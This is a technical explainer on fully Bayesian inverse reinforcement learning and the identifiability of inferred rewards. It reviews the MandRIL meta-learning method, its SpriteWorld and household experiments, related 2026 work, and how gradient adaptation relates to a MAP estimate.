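# Fully Bayesian inference of rewards and goals from demonstrations, and how it differs from point-estimate meta-learning

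## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from demonstrations. A demonstration is a sequence of states of the world, each paired with the action that a person, animal or machine took there. The reward function scores states or actions, and so expresses what the demonstrator wanted. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a known reward and finds behaviour that earns a lot of it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the inverse problem back to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could recover the coefficients of a cost function by watching an optimal controller. Economists began studying it in the 1970s. Stuart Russell posed it for machine learning in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement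 learning*.

Ng and Russell had two uses in mind for inferred rewards, quoted in the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026): modelling how people and animals learn, and giving a machine a reward from which it can learn to behave well. For the second use, the case for inferring a reward instead of copying the actions is that a reward is often much shorter to write down than the behaviour it produces, and should carry over to new circumstances. For example, knowing that a cyclist avoids hills still helps to predict her route after a bridge closes, when a turn-by-turn copy of her old route across it no longer works.

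Several different rewards usually fit the same demonstrations, which is why the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls inferring the reward an inherently ill-posed problem. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods return just one of the rewards that fit, as a point estimate. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) presents MandRIL, a method that uses experience of earlier tasks so that this estimate can be good even after very few demonstrations. A Bayesian method instead returns a probability for every candidate reward, so whoever acts on the result can see how much doubt remains and what it is about.

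### The setting

The usual mathematical framework is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is one run of states and actions, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along it. A goal is a special case of a reward that is nonzero only when some condition holds, such as the kettle being full.

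The quantity that links rewards to behaviour is the Q-value, $Q^*(s,a)$: the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

Solving this equation for a given reward is a planning problem, which takes a lot of computation in a large environment. In IRL the learner is given everything in the MDP except the reward and, in harder versions, the transition probabilities.

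### Bayes' rule and the model of the demonstrator

Write $D$ for the demonstrations. Bayes' rule for rewards is then

$$p(r \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid r)\,p(r)}{p(D)}.$$

The prior $p(r)$ is the learner's belief about the reward before seeing any behaviour, the likelihood $p(D \mid r)$ is the probability that someone with reward $r$ would have behaved as the demonstrator did, and the posterior $p(r \mid D)$ is the updated belief. The likelihood requires an assumed model of the demonstrator, because the MDP does not specify how a person with a given reward acts.

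The simplest candidate is a demonstrator who never errs, and it breaks at once. A single wrong turn has probability zero under the true reward, so Bayes' rule eliminates the true reward for good. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the perfect expert with a fallible one whose costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The field now calls such a demonstrator Boltzmann-rational:

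$$p(D \mid r) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\right)}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliable the demonstrator is. At $\beta = 0$ the demonstrator chooses uniformly at random, and as $\beta$ grows their choices approach optimal ones. Only differences between Q-values in the same state matter. With two actions, the probability of choosing the first is $1/(1+e^{-\beta\,\times\,\text{gap}})$, where the gap is its Q-value minus the other's. Multiplying the steps together assumes that the demonstrator follows one unchanging policy. The model also assumes that the demonstrator is pursuing the reward, and Ramachandran and Amir explicitly exclude an expert who makes random moves to explore. The transition probabilities drop out because they contribute the same factor under every reward, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026)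 point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. But evaluating the likelihood of each new candidate reward still requires planning to find its $Q^*$.

The other common likelihood scores whole trajectories instead of single choices. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it, and MandRIL uses it:

$$p(\tau \mid r) = \frac{\exp(R(\tau))}{Z}.$$

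Here $R(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$, and $Z$ is the sum of $\exp(R)$ over every trajectory the demonstrator could have produced. The name comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most uncertain of all the distributions that match the data.

The two models can make different predictions about the same person. Suppose that going left opens one route with a return of 1 and going right opens three routes, each with a return of 1. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator goes left and right equally often, because the two actions have equal value. The maximum-entropy model gives all four routes the same probability, so it predicts that the demonstrator will go right three times in four. A learner that sees someone go right will therefore draw different conclusions depending on which model it uses.

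Worse, the trajectory formula is sound only for deterministic environments, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) show in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, a traveller can take a sure two-step path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends somewhere worth −100. Multiplying in the transition probabilities does not fix the formula. Without discounting, and with each reward counted once, the sure path gets weight $e$, the lucky shortcut $e/2$, and the unlucky shortcut practically nothing. The model then predicts that a third of travellers take the shortcut and arrive, and almost none take it and fail, even though the shortcut fails half the time. A learner using this model could watch someone take the shortcut and reach the goal, and still believe that the bad ending is worth −100 to them. Maximum causal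 entropy IRL corrects this by averaging over chance outcomes inside each Q-value before comparing actions.

### A worked example

Ramachandran and Amir motivate the Bayesian approach with a four-state diagram. The expert keeps returning to a state $s_1$, where its preferred action leads to $s_1$, $s_2$ or $s_3$ with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Because the action can lead to any of these three states, a high reward at any one of them would explain the behaviour.

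In a smaller example, a demonstrator in a corridor can go left or right, and the learner considers three equally likely rewards, A, B and C. The Q-value of going left is 1 higher than that of going right under A, 1 lower under B, and the same under C. The demonstrator goes left twice, with $\beta = 2$. The learner can then take a new action, which gives a reward of +1 under A and B but −10 under C, or decline and get 0.

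| Reward | Gap, left over right | Probability of one left | Probability of two lefts | Posterior | Payoff of the new action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0.881 | 0.776 | 0.746 | +1 |
| B | −1 | 0.119 | 0.014 | 0.014 | +1 |
| C | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.240 | −10 |

The posterior column is the two-lefts column divided by its sum, 1.040. The reward with the highest posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, is A. A learner that keeps only A takes the new action and expects to gain 1. The same action's average value over the whole posterior is 0.746 + 0.014 − 2.404, or about −1.64.

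The estimate was reasonable, since A is three times as probable as C. The harm comes from ignoring the remaining quarter of the probability, which falls on C, where the action leads to losses. Each further left multiplies the odds of A over C by about 1.76, so the average payoff rises to −0.03 after four lefts in a row and +0.39 after five. A learner with the full posterior declines the action until the fifth left, while the MAP learner would have taken it after one.

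Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the highest expected return is the one that is optimal for the posterior mean reward. For any fixed policy, the return is a linear function of the reward, so its average over the posterior equals its return under the mean reward. Finding the best policy therefore takes one more planning problem instead of one for every candidate reward. They also show that Ng and Russell's original point-estimate algorithm has an implicit prior. When the expert is optimal and the learner knows the expert's whole policy, the algorithm returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior, which favours rewards close to zero.

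### What more data cannot settle

Two lefts are very little evidence, and most of the doubt in the corridor would disappear with a longer recording. Some doubt never does. Bayes' rule in odds form makes the difference plain:

$$\frac{p(r_1 \mid D)}{p(r_2 \mid D)} = \frac{p(D \mid r_1)}{p(D \mid r_2)} \times \frac{p(r_1)}{p(r_2)}.$$

If $r_1$ and $r_2$ produce exactly the same behaviour, the likelihood ratio equals 1 for every demonstration, so the posterior odds stay equal to the prior odds however many demonstrations are observed. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this is a property of the model, so a better estimator would not change it.

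How many rewards are in this position depends on the demonstrator model. The standard example is a constant reward, which is the same whatever happens. It makes every action optimal, so it fits anything a perfect demonstrator might do. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that people have drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from this example, because under the maximum-entropy model a constant reward does not explain all behavior. The corridor example shows this. Reward C favors neither left nor right, just as a constant reward would, and it becomes less probable with every left move because it predicts left and right moves equally often.

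Similarly, if reward A is multiplied by three, a perfect demonstrator still goes left. But a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 2$ now goes left 99.8% of the time instead of 88%, so a learner that knows $\beta$ can infer the scale of the reward from how often the demonstrator makes mistakes. If the learner must also infer $\beta$, it can recover only the product of $\beta$ and the reward, because tripling the reward and dividing $\beta$ by three gives the original behaviour.

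Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, determine exactly which rewards remain possible after infinite data. If we fully know a perfect demonstrator's policy, including every tie between equally good actions, we can narrow the rewards only to those with the same best actions in every state. The policy of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with known $\beta$ leaves a much smaller set, so, somewhat surprisingly, a demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than a perfect one. This holds only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula, and human mistakes often don't.

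What survives even then includes potential shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, and $\Phi$ is 10 inside a park and 0 everywhere else. The new reward adds 9 for entering the park and subtracts 10 for leaving. Someone who walks straight through leaves one step after entering, so the penalty is discounted to 9 and cancels the bonus. Lingering doesn't help either, because the new reward subtracts 1 for each step spent inside. In general, shaping lowers every Q-value in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so it doesn't change the differences between them.

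The second remaining ambiguity, which Skalse and colleagues call S'-redistribution, arises only when the reward depends on where an action leads. A step that gives a reward of +5 or −5 with equal probability has the same expected reward as a step that always gives 0, so the demonstrator treats them alike.

Cao and colleagues reach the size of the gap by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward on state-action pairs has $nk$ free numbers. A policy has only $n(k-1)$, since the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves $n$ numbers undetermined, one per state. For a demonstrator who maximises return plus a bonus of $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices (the causal-entropy model, with $\lambda$ in the role of $1/\beta$), they prove that *any* function $v$ on the states yields a reward that fits an observed policy $\pi$:

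$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')].$$

The function $v$ is the demonstrator's value function, the return it expects from each state onwards. Behaviour alone cannot separate the demonstrator's immediate reward from the reward it expects later. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result from finite state and action spaces to very general ones. Ortega (2026) finds a related limit in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*. When a change in behaviour is literally a Bayesian update, it determines the relative incentives within a context but not the absolute level of reward.

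This ambiguity often doesn't matter in practice. If the learner only wants an optimal policy for the environment in which it watched the demonstrator, all the remaining candidate rewards recommend the same best actions, and Skalse and colleagues count the ambiguity as harmless. It can cause problems when the environment changes, and handling such changes was the main reason for inferring a reward. Suppose a learner has stored the park bonus as 9 points for the action "walk north from the gate", and someone re-routes the path so that walking north leads back to the gate. The learner never incurs the penalty for leaving the park, so it walks in circles, collecting 9 points a step. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for rewards that depend on the next state, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can have any expected value wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones.

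The demonstrator may also have had no opportunity to show a preference. A fourth reward, D, could agree with A about everything in the corridor but score the new action at −10. That action opens a door that the demonstrator's corridor does not have, so no recording from there can distinguish A from D. If all four rewards start equally likely, then after a long run of lefts A and D each hold half the probability, and the average payoff of opening the door settles at −4.5. It would be positive only if the prior gave D less than one eleventh of the combined probability of A and D.

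Demonstrations from more than one environment might identify the reward. Cao and colleagues show that observing behavior under the same reward in two environments, or under two discount factors, determines the reward up to an additive constant, provided the two differ enough in a sense they define. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change any choices. The condition concerns a system of linear equations. If the two environments are nearly alike, the system is close to degenerate, so small errors in estimating the two policies cause large errors in the reward.

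### The parts of a fully Bayesian treatment

Bayesian reward inference needs a prior, a demonstrator model, a way to compute the posterior, and a rule for acting on it.

The choice of prior deserves more thought than it tends to get, because some questions about the reward can't be settled by any number of demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a learner that knows nothing, a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states probably carry negligible reward, and a Beta prior with peaks at both extremes when only a few states are goals. For adventure games, where neighbouring states tend to have related rewards, they use the Ising model from physics, which ties each state's reward to its neighbours'. A learner can also estimate the prior from earlier tasks. In empirical Bayes, it picks the single prior that fits those tasks best. A fully Bayesian learner stays uncertain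 about the prior as well, and averages over that uncertainty when it acts.

The demonstrator model may also be wrong, and an error in it can make the posterior concentrate on the wrong reward. Skalse and colleagues note that people are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational, but their theorems assume that the data come from the model the learner uses.

The corridor example was easy to compute because it had only three candidate rewards to sum over. An environment with 100 states and ten possible reward levels in each has $10^{100}$ candidates, and computing the likelihood of each one requires solving a planning problem. Summing over all of them to get $p(D)$ is infeasible, so every practical method uses an approximation.

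A learner need not choose actions by their average return. Bajgar and colleagues also consider CVaR, the mean outcome over a given share of the worst cases, which suits a learner that cares more about avoiding disasters than about typical results. After five lefts, the new action in the corridor has a positive average return, and a learner that maximises expected return takes it. But reward C still has a probability of 5.6%, so the worst 5% of cases all give −10, and a learner that uses CVaR at the 5% level still declines the action.

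## MandRIL: meta-learning a starting point for reward inference

Unlike the corridor learner, a household robot that works from camera images usually needs a neural network to turn an image into a reward. Such a network has thousands of weights, far more than five demonstrations can determine. Suppose someone walks to a cup five times and crosses a blue carpet each time. A network can fit all five recordings by rewarding either cups or blue pixels. If it learns to reward blue pixels, the robot will fail in a house with grey carpets. Xu and colleagues liken the problem to fitting a whole probability distribution to a few data points.

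Researchers had mostly avoided this difficulty by picking a few relevant quantities by hand, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and learning only how much each one matters. Those choices act as a strong prior, but someone has to design a new one for every problem. MandRIL, short for Meta Reward and Intention Learning, learns the prior from demonstrations of other tasks.

*Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Habryka, 2018) measures how much related tasks can help in a simpler setting. The environment is a 9-by-9 grid of dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. Three simulated demonstrators agree about dirt, grass and lava but differ over gold and silver. The learner gets 1,000 trajectories from each of two demonstrators and only a few from the third, and must estimate a separate reward for every cell. It needed at least 50 trajectories from the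 third demonstrator to find a good policy when it used only those, even in the best of five runs. Two were enough in every run when the learner used all three demonstrators' trajectories, with a penalty that pulls each demonstrator's reward towards the average of the three.

The penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on the average. Gleave and Habryka point out that the penalty may not carry over to neural networks, because a small change to some weights can alter the reward a lot while a large change to others has almost no effect. For a network, the learner also has to find starting weights that make small changes useful.

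### How the algorithm works

MandRIL extends model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a method that looks for starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent give good results on a new task. All tasks share the starting weights $\theta$, and those steps produce separate weights $\phi$ for each task. During training, the algorithm splits each task's demonstrations into two groups, adapts the reward using the first, and checks the result against the second.

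The adaptation follows the gradient of the maximum-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability of the demonstrations under the trajectory model:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{\partial r_\theta}{\partial \theta}\left(\mathbb{E}[\mu] - \mu_D\right).$$

Here $\mu_D$ is how often the demonstrations visit each state-action pair, and $\mathbb{E}[\mu]$ is the expected visit frequency for a demonstrator with the current reward. The factor in front converts a desired change in the reward into a change in the network's weights. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the reward for pairs the demonstrator visited more often than expected and lowers it for pairs visited less often. Computing $\mathbb{E}[\mu]$ requires solving a planning problem for the current reward, then calculating how often the resulting policy visits each pair.

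The inner update is one such step, with step size $\alpha$, on the first group of demonstrations:

$$\phi = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^{\text{tr}}(\theta).$$

For example, suppose a demonstrator can walk either to the kitchen or to the bedroom, and the reward has one number for each, both starting at 0. The model gives each room a probability of 50%. A single demonstration goes to the kitchen, so the gradient is −0.5 for the kitchen and +0.5 for the bedroom. With $\alpha = 1$, the rewards become 0.5 and −0.5, and the model now gives the kitchen a probability of 73%. Repeating the step on the same demonstration raises this to 98% after 20 steps, and further steps would keep pushing it towards 100%, although the evidence is still one walk to the kitchen. Stopping early keeps the reward near $\theta$, so $\theta$ acts loosely as a prior.

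The outer loss then scores the adapted rewards on the held-out demonstrations of all $N$ training tasks:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_i^{\text{test}}\left(\theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i^{\text{tr}}(\theta)\right).$$

If the inner step fits an accidental feature of the first group, such as the blue carpet, the second group may reveal the mistake. MandRIL's loss does not require $\theta$ itself to be a good reward for any task. Ordinary pretraining, by contrast, follows the average gradient across tasks and produces a single compromise reward.

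Minimising the outer loss requires differentiating through the inner update. By the chain rule, the gradient of the held-out loss with respect to $\phi$ gets multiplied by

$$\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial \theta} = I - \alpha \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}^{\text{tr}}}{\partial \theta^2}.$$

The second derivative appears because moving the starting point also changes the inner step. New starting weights give a new reward, under which the model expects different visits, and the inner gradient depends on those expected visits. So the algorithm needs to know how sensitive the visits are to the reward. Xu and colleagues show that this sensitivity equals the covariance of the visits across trajectories:

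$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mu]}{\partial r} = \text{Cov}[\mu].$$

Raising the reward in one place increases visits to places that tend to lie on the same trajectories and reduces visits to places that don't. In the two-room example, the kitchen's visits have a variance of 0.25 and a covariance of −0.25 with the bedroom's. Suppose the outer loop gives the kitchen a small head start. The model's predicted visits to the kitchen then rise slightly, which brings them closer to the demonstration. This shortens the inner step and cancels half of the head start. An outer gradient that ignored this effect would be twice as large as it should be.

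Xu and colleagues derive the full covariance matrix in an appendix, but their formula for the outer gradient keeps only the diagonal, which is the effect of each place's reward on visits to that place. In the two-room example, only half of the head start remains, but a calculation from the diagonal alone would give three quarters.

On a new task, the learner repeats the inner update with whatever demonstrations it has. Xu and colleagues found that taking many more steps than in training helped. Even a model trained with one inner step kept improving up to 20 steps.

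### SpriteWorld

The first experiment uses SpriteWorld, a family of navigation tasks with graphics from the game *StarCraft*, to test whether the learned reward depends on the right objects in an image. Each task places three sprites, drawn from a set of 100, on randomly generated terrain. One sprite is the goal and the other two are obstacles. The demonstrator receives a penalty of 1 for stepping onto dirt, 2 for grass and 8 for an obstacle. The reward network receives an 80-by-80-pixel image and outputs a reward for each of 400 grid cells.

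Xu and colleagues show the learner demonstrations in one arrangement of objects, then test its learned reward in another arrangement of the same objects, so memorising a route doesn't help. They measure the value difference, which is the return lost by acting optimally for the learned reward instead of the true one. They trained MandRIL on 1,000 environments and evaluated it on 32.

With fewer than ten demonstrations, MandRIL did well and the other methods overfitted. The strongest alternative, training a network from scratch, caught up at about 20 demonstrations. A good prior should help less as data accumulate. Following the average gradient across all tasks gave a worse starting point than random weights, an effect known as negative transfer. Pretraining on a single task did about as well as random weights.

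Xu and colleagues also tried two networks that take the demonstrations as input and must learn the whole inference procedure, with no built-in gradient step. Both generalised poorly, and the recurrent one had a value difference above 60 in every test. Every method did well when the objects were arranged as they had been in the demonstrations, provided it had enough demonstrations. The failures after rearrangement are therefore good evidence of overfitting, since the networks could reproduce the demonstrated routes without having learned which objects mattered.

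MandRIL kept its lead when the test used sprites that were absent from training, though this test drew on only five new sprites.

### Household tasks

The second experiment uses simulated houses from the SUNCG dataset, with tasks adapted from *From Language to Goals* (2019), which inferred rewards from written instructions. Xu and colleagues removed the instructions, so the reward had to be inferred from the demonstrations alone. In the navigation task, the demonstrator walks to an object or a room. In the pick-and-place task, they collect an object and take it somewhere else, such as a cup to the bedroom. The reward network receives a first-person panorama in which the simulator has already labelled every pixel with one of 61 object classes, so the network doesn't have to learn to recognise objects.

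Of the 1,413 tasks, 1,004 were for training. Another 236 used new combinations of objects and places in the same houses, and 173 took place in houses the learner had never seen. Each episode begins with 30 random moves, because the learner could succeed by memorising the demonstrations if the starting point were fixed. The table gives success rates in percent with five demonstrations, averaged over three training runs.

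| Method | Pick, known houses | Navigate, known houses | Total, known houses | Pick, new houses | Navigate, new houses | Total, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying actions | 0.4 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 9.4 |
| Average-gradient pretraining | 37.3 | 83.7 | 60.8 | 38.3 | 89.7 | 73.3 |
| Reward from scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 65.4 | 48.1 | 89.9 | 76.5 |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 6.0 | 35.3 | 20.7 | 4.3 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
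| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 77.3 | 56.3 | 91.0 | 82.6 |

On new tasks in known houses, MandRIL succeeded 77.3% of the time, against 65.4% for a reward trained from scratch. In new houses, the figures were 82.6% and 76.5%. Before adapting to the demonstrations, MandRIL succeeded only 20.7% of the time in known houses and 25.3% in new ones, so the starting weights are not a usable reward on their own, and most of the success comes from adaptation.

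MandRIL's totals look too high. In the other four rows, the total for known houses is close to a plain average of the pick and navigate columns. For MandRIL, that average is 71.5%, but the reported total is 77.3%. For new houses, the weights implied by the other rows would give MandRIL a total of about 80%, also lower than reported. The separate columns are safer to rely on. They show gains of 8 to 10 points on pick-and-place tasks and 1 to 3 points on navigation, where training from scratch already succeeded almost 90% of the time.

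Training from scratch is a strong baseline because "few-shot" refers only to the number of demonstrations. The learner must evaluate the reward everywhere in the house to compute the expected visits, so even a network trained from scratch processes about 2,258 images per house. A learner that copies actions trains only on the states the demonstrator visited, and it failed almost completely.

### One reward and no measure of doubt

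MandRIL returns a point estimate of the reward, so its output doesn't show whether the five demonstrations fit "take the cup to the bedroom" and "take the cup to the bed" equally well. The maximum-entropy model assigns probabilities to trajectories, but these describe how erratically a demonstrator with that reward would behave, not how uncertain the reward is. In the two-room example, the kitchen's probability rose from 73% to 98% with no new evidence, so it doesn't measure confidence.

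MandRIL also assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities and that the states are few enough to plan over exactly, as Gleave and Habryka note. It needs demonstrations already sorted by task, which are hard to gather, according to *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduces PEMIRL. Gleave and Habryka tried to lift the first two restrictions by combining meta-learning with adversarial IRL, which estimates expected visits by running a policy in a simulator. On simulated robots with several possible tasks, adversarial IRL performed badly even with ample demonstrations of a single task, and the meta-learned version inherited the problem.

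MandRIL also assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. The new sprites and houses depart from that distribution somewhat, but both experiments use the same kinds of task in training and testing. If a demonstrator did something quite different, MandRIL would still take its gradient steps from $\theta$ and return a reward, with no indication that the training tasks were a poor guide.

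Xu and colleagues observe that a few gradient steps from $\theta$ resemble a MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior, at least for simple models, and write that this hints at extensions using "more fully Bayesian approaches to reward and goal inference". Their conclusion proposes future work on unknown dynamics or on "more fully probabilistic approaches to reward and goal inference", but they don't specify an algorithm for either. MandRIL has a single value for $\phi$ and a single value for $\theta$. A fully Bayesian successor would need a distribution over $\phi$, to show which rewards still fit a new task, and another over $\theta$, to show how well the earlier tasks had established the prior.

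### Few-shot reward inference in 2026

Recent work has focused on other weaknesses. In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) object that meta-learning methods such as MandRIL need access to the environment of every training task. For example, someone may have recordings of robots cleaning many homes but be unable to recreate those homes. Liu and Zhang's method, MPG, requires only recordings from related tasks, a few demonstrations of the new task and a chance to practise it.

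MPG builds its reward from two parts:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a,s') = d(s,a) + \lambda\left[p(s) - p(s')\right].$$

The first part, $d$, comes from a network that takes one demonstration of a task and a state-action pair, and estimates the probability that an expert at that task produced the pair. Its negative examples are expert behaviour on other tasks and the learner's own attempts. The second part uses $p$, an estimate of the number of steps from a state to the nearest one an expert would visit. The learner gets a bonus for reducing this distance, which helps it recover when it strays. Apart from discounting, the bonus has the form of potential shaping, so it mostly makes the task easier to learn and gives little information about what the demonstrator wants.

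Liu and Zhang tested MPG on a maze, a block-stacking task and seven robot manipulation tasks, with 2 to 25 demonstrations of each and 200 of each related task. It succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the best of nine other methods, picked separately for each task. It came first on eight of the nine tasks, though some of the margins were small compared with the variation between runs. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, it no longer had a clear advantage.

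The nine other methods did not include MandRIL, whose exact planning step would not work with continuous states. They did include PEMIRL, which averaged only 11.0%. Liu and Zhang attribute this to PEMIRL having to meta-train on many tasks within a fixed budget. PEMIRL also started from a worse policy, since Liu and Zhang initialised the other methods' policies by copying the demonstrations. The result shows that meta-learning can be a poor use of a training budget when only one new task matters, but it doesn't show how the methods compare when there are many.

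MPG still produces a point estimate. The probability $d$ concerns whether an action looks expert, and MPG has no distribution over what the expert wants. Its reward also changes with the policy throughout training, and Liu and Zhang acknowledge that it can't be reused to train a new policy from scratch. Without that reuse, MPG loses much of the advantage of inferring a reward instead of copying actions.

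In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) limit overfitting by restricting the form of the reward. In FLORA, their system, a language model writes a short program that scores progress from the tracked motion of objects, and an optimiser tunes the program's numerical parameters using five demonstrations. When they replaced the program with an unrestricted neural network, the network's scores rose more steadily during new successful runs, with a rank correlation with time of 0.99 instead of 0.97. But the network was worse at ranking successes, partial successes and random behaviour, and the correlation with the true ranking fell from 0.80 to 0.60. It had learned what success looks like but not how to recognise failure, which the five demonstrations never showed.

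On a real robot arm, FLORA's reward helped a policy learn to open a box in 20 minutes, and the policy succeeded in all 20 attempts. The same reward also worked for two unfamiliar boxes, with 18 and 17 successes in 20 attempts after 30 minutes of training. FLORA uses the potential-shaping formula to add its program to a separate signal of whether the task succeeded. That signal therefore defines the goal, and FLORA uses the demonstrations only to learn how to measure progress towards it.

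Much of robotics now avoids inferring a new reward for every task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 methods that use large pretrained models to judge a robot's behaviour against a task description, which may be a sentence, a goal image or a demonstration. When the description is a sentence, the evaluator has much less to infer about what someone wants, but it can still be unclear whether the robot did the task. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on real-robot videos, some missing the decisive camera view, and none indicated that the evidence was insufficient to judge.

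## Gradient adaptation as a single-point Bayesian estimate

The comparison between a few gradient steps and a MAP estimate comes from *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* by Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018). They study MAML, the general method behind MandRIL, and start from a model with two levels of unknowns. The shared parameters $\theta$ generate the parameters $\phi_j$ of each task $j$, and $\phi_j$ generates that task's data $D_j$. In reward inference, $\phi_j$ is the reward for one task, such as taking a cup to the bedroom, and $\theta$ describes what the rewards of household tasks have in common. Given $\theta$, the probability of the data from all $J$ tasks is the marginal likelihood:

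$$p(D_1,\dots,D_J \mid \theta) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} \int p(D_j \mid \phi_j)\, p(\phi_j \mid \theta)\, d\phi_j.$$

Each integral averages over all possible values of $\phi_j$, weighted by their probability under $\theta$. Empirical Bayes picks the $\theta$ that maximises the product of these integrals.

Nobody can compute these integrals exactly for a large neural network. MAML puts a single value $\hat\phi_j$, the result of its inner gradient steps, in place of each one:

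$$-\log p(D_1,\dots,D_J \mid \theta) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{J} -\log p(D_j^{\text{test}} \mid \hat\phi_j).$$

The right-hand side is MAML's outer loss. Strictly, it approximates the probability of the held-out data given the adaptation data, since only the held-out data appear in it. The substitution can be inaccurate unless the adaptation data leave only a narrow range of plausible $\phi_j$.

### What a fixed number of steps computes

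The value $\hat\phi_j$ has an exact Bayesian meaning when the loss is quadratic. Take a single parameter and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}h(\phi - \phi^*)^2$, where $\phi^*$ is the value that fits the data best and $h$ is the curvature. One measurement of $\phi$ with noise variance 1 gives $h = 1$, and more data or less noise gives a larger $h$. Each gradient step with step size $\alpha$ multiplies the distance to $\phi^*$ by $1 - \alpha h$, so after $k$ steps from $\theta$

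$$\phi_k = \phi^* + (1-\alpha h)^k(\theta - \phi^*).$$

Now suppose instead that a learner has a Gaussian prior on $\phi$ with mean $\theta$ and variance $q$. Its MAP estimate minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}h(\phi-\phi^*)^2 + (\phi-\theta)^2/2q$, which gives

$$\phi_{\text{MAP}} = \phi^* + \frac{1}{1+hq}(\theta - \phi^*).$$

The two answers agree when $1 + hq = (1-\alpha h)^{-k}$, or

$$q = \frac{(1-\alpha h)^{-k} - 1}{h}.$$

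The posterior in this model is also Gaussian, with variance $1/(h + 1/q)$. For $h = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the numbers are:

| Gradient steps | Weight left on $\theta$ | Implied prior variance $q$ | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 7.2 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | about 37,600 | 1.00 |

Gradient descent returns only $\phi_k$. The last column follows from the same assumptions, but MAML never reports it.

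With many parameters, the formula applies separately along each principal direction of the loss, a result Grant and colleagues take from a 1996 paper by Reginaldo Santos. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues recovered this result numerically in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026). When training stops early, the loss still has a slope at the final weights, so any penalty that would make those weights optimal must have the opposite slope there. The paper uses this condition to estimate the penalty in a linear regression with ten coefficients, stopped after 500 steps. Ten runs on separate datasets were enough to recover the whole matrix that the theory predicts.

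### A prior that moves

Strictly, $q$ is not a prior, because a prior is fixed before the learner sees the task's data. $q$ is not fixed, partly because it depends on the number of gradient steps, and MandRIL can take one step in training and 20 on a new task. In the table, that change makes the implied variance 65 times larger. The outer loop would have chosen $\theta$ as the centre of the narrow prior, but at test time $\theta$ would be the centre of the wide one. Xu and colleagues found that the extra steps helped, which suggests that the prior implied by a single step was too narrow for the new tasks.

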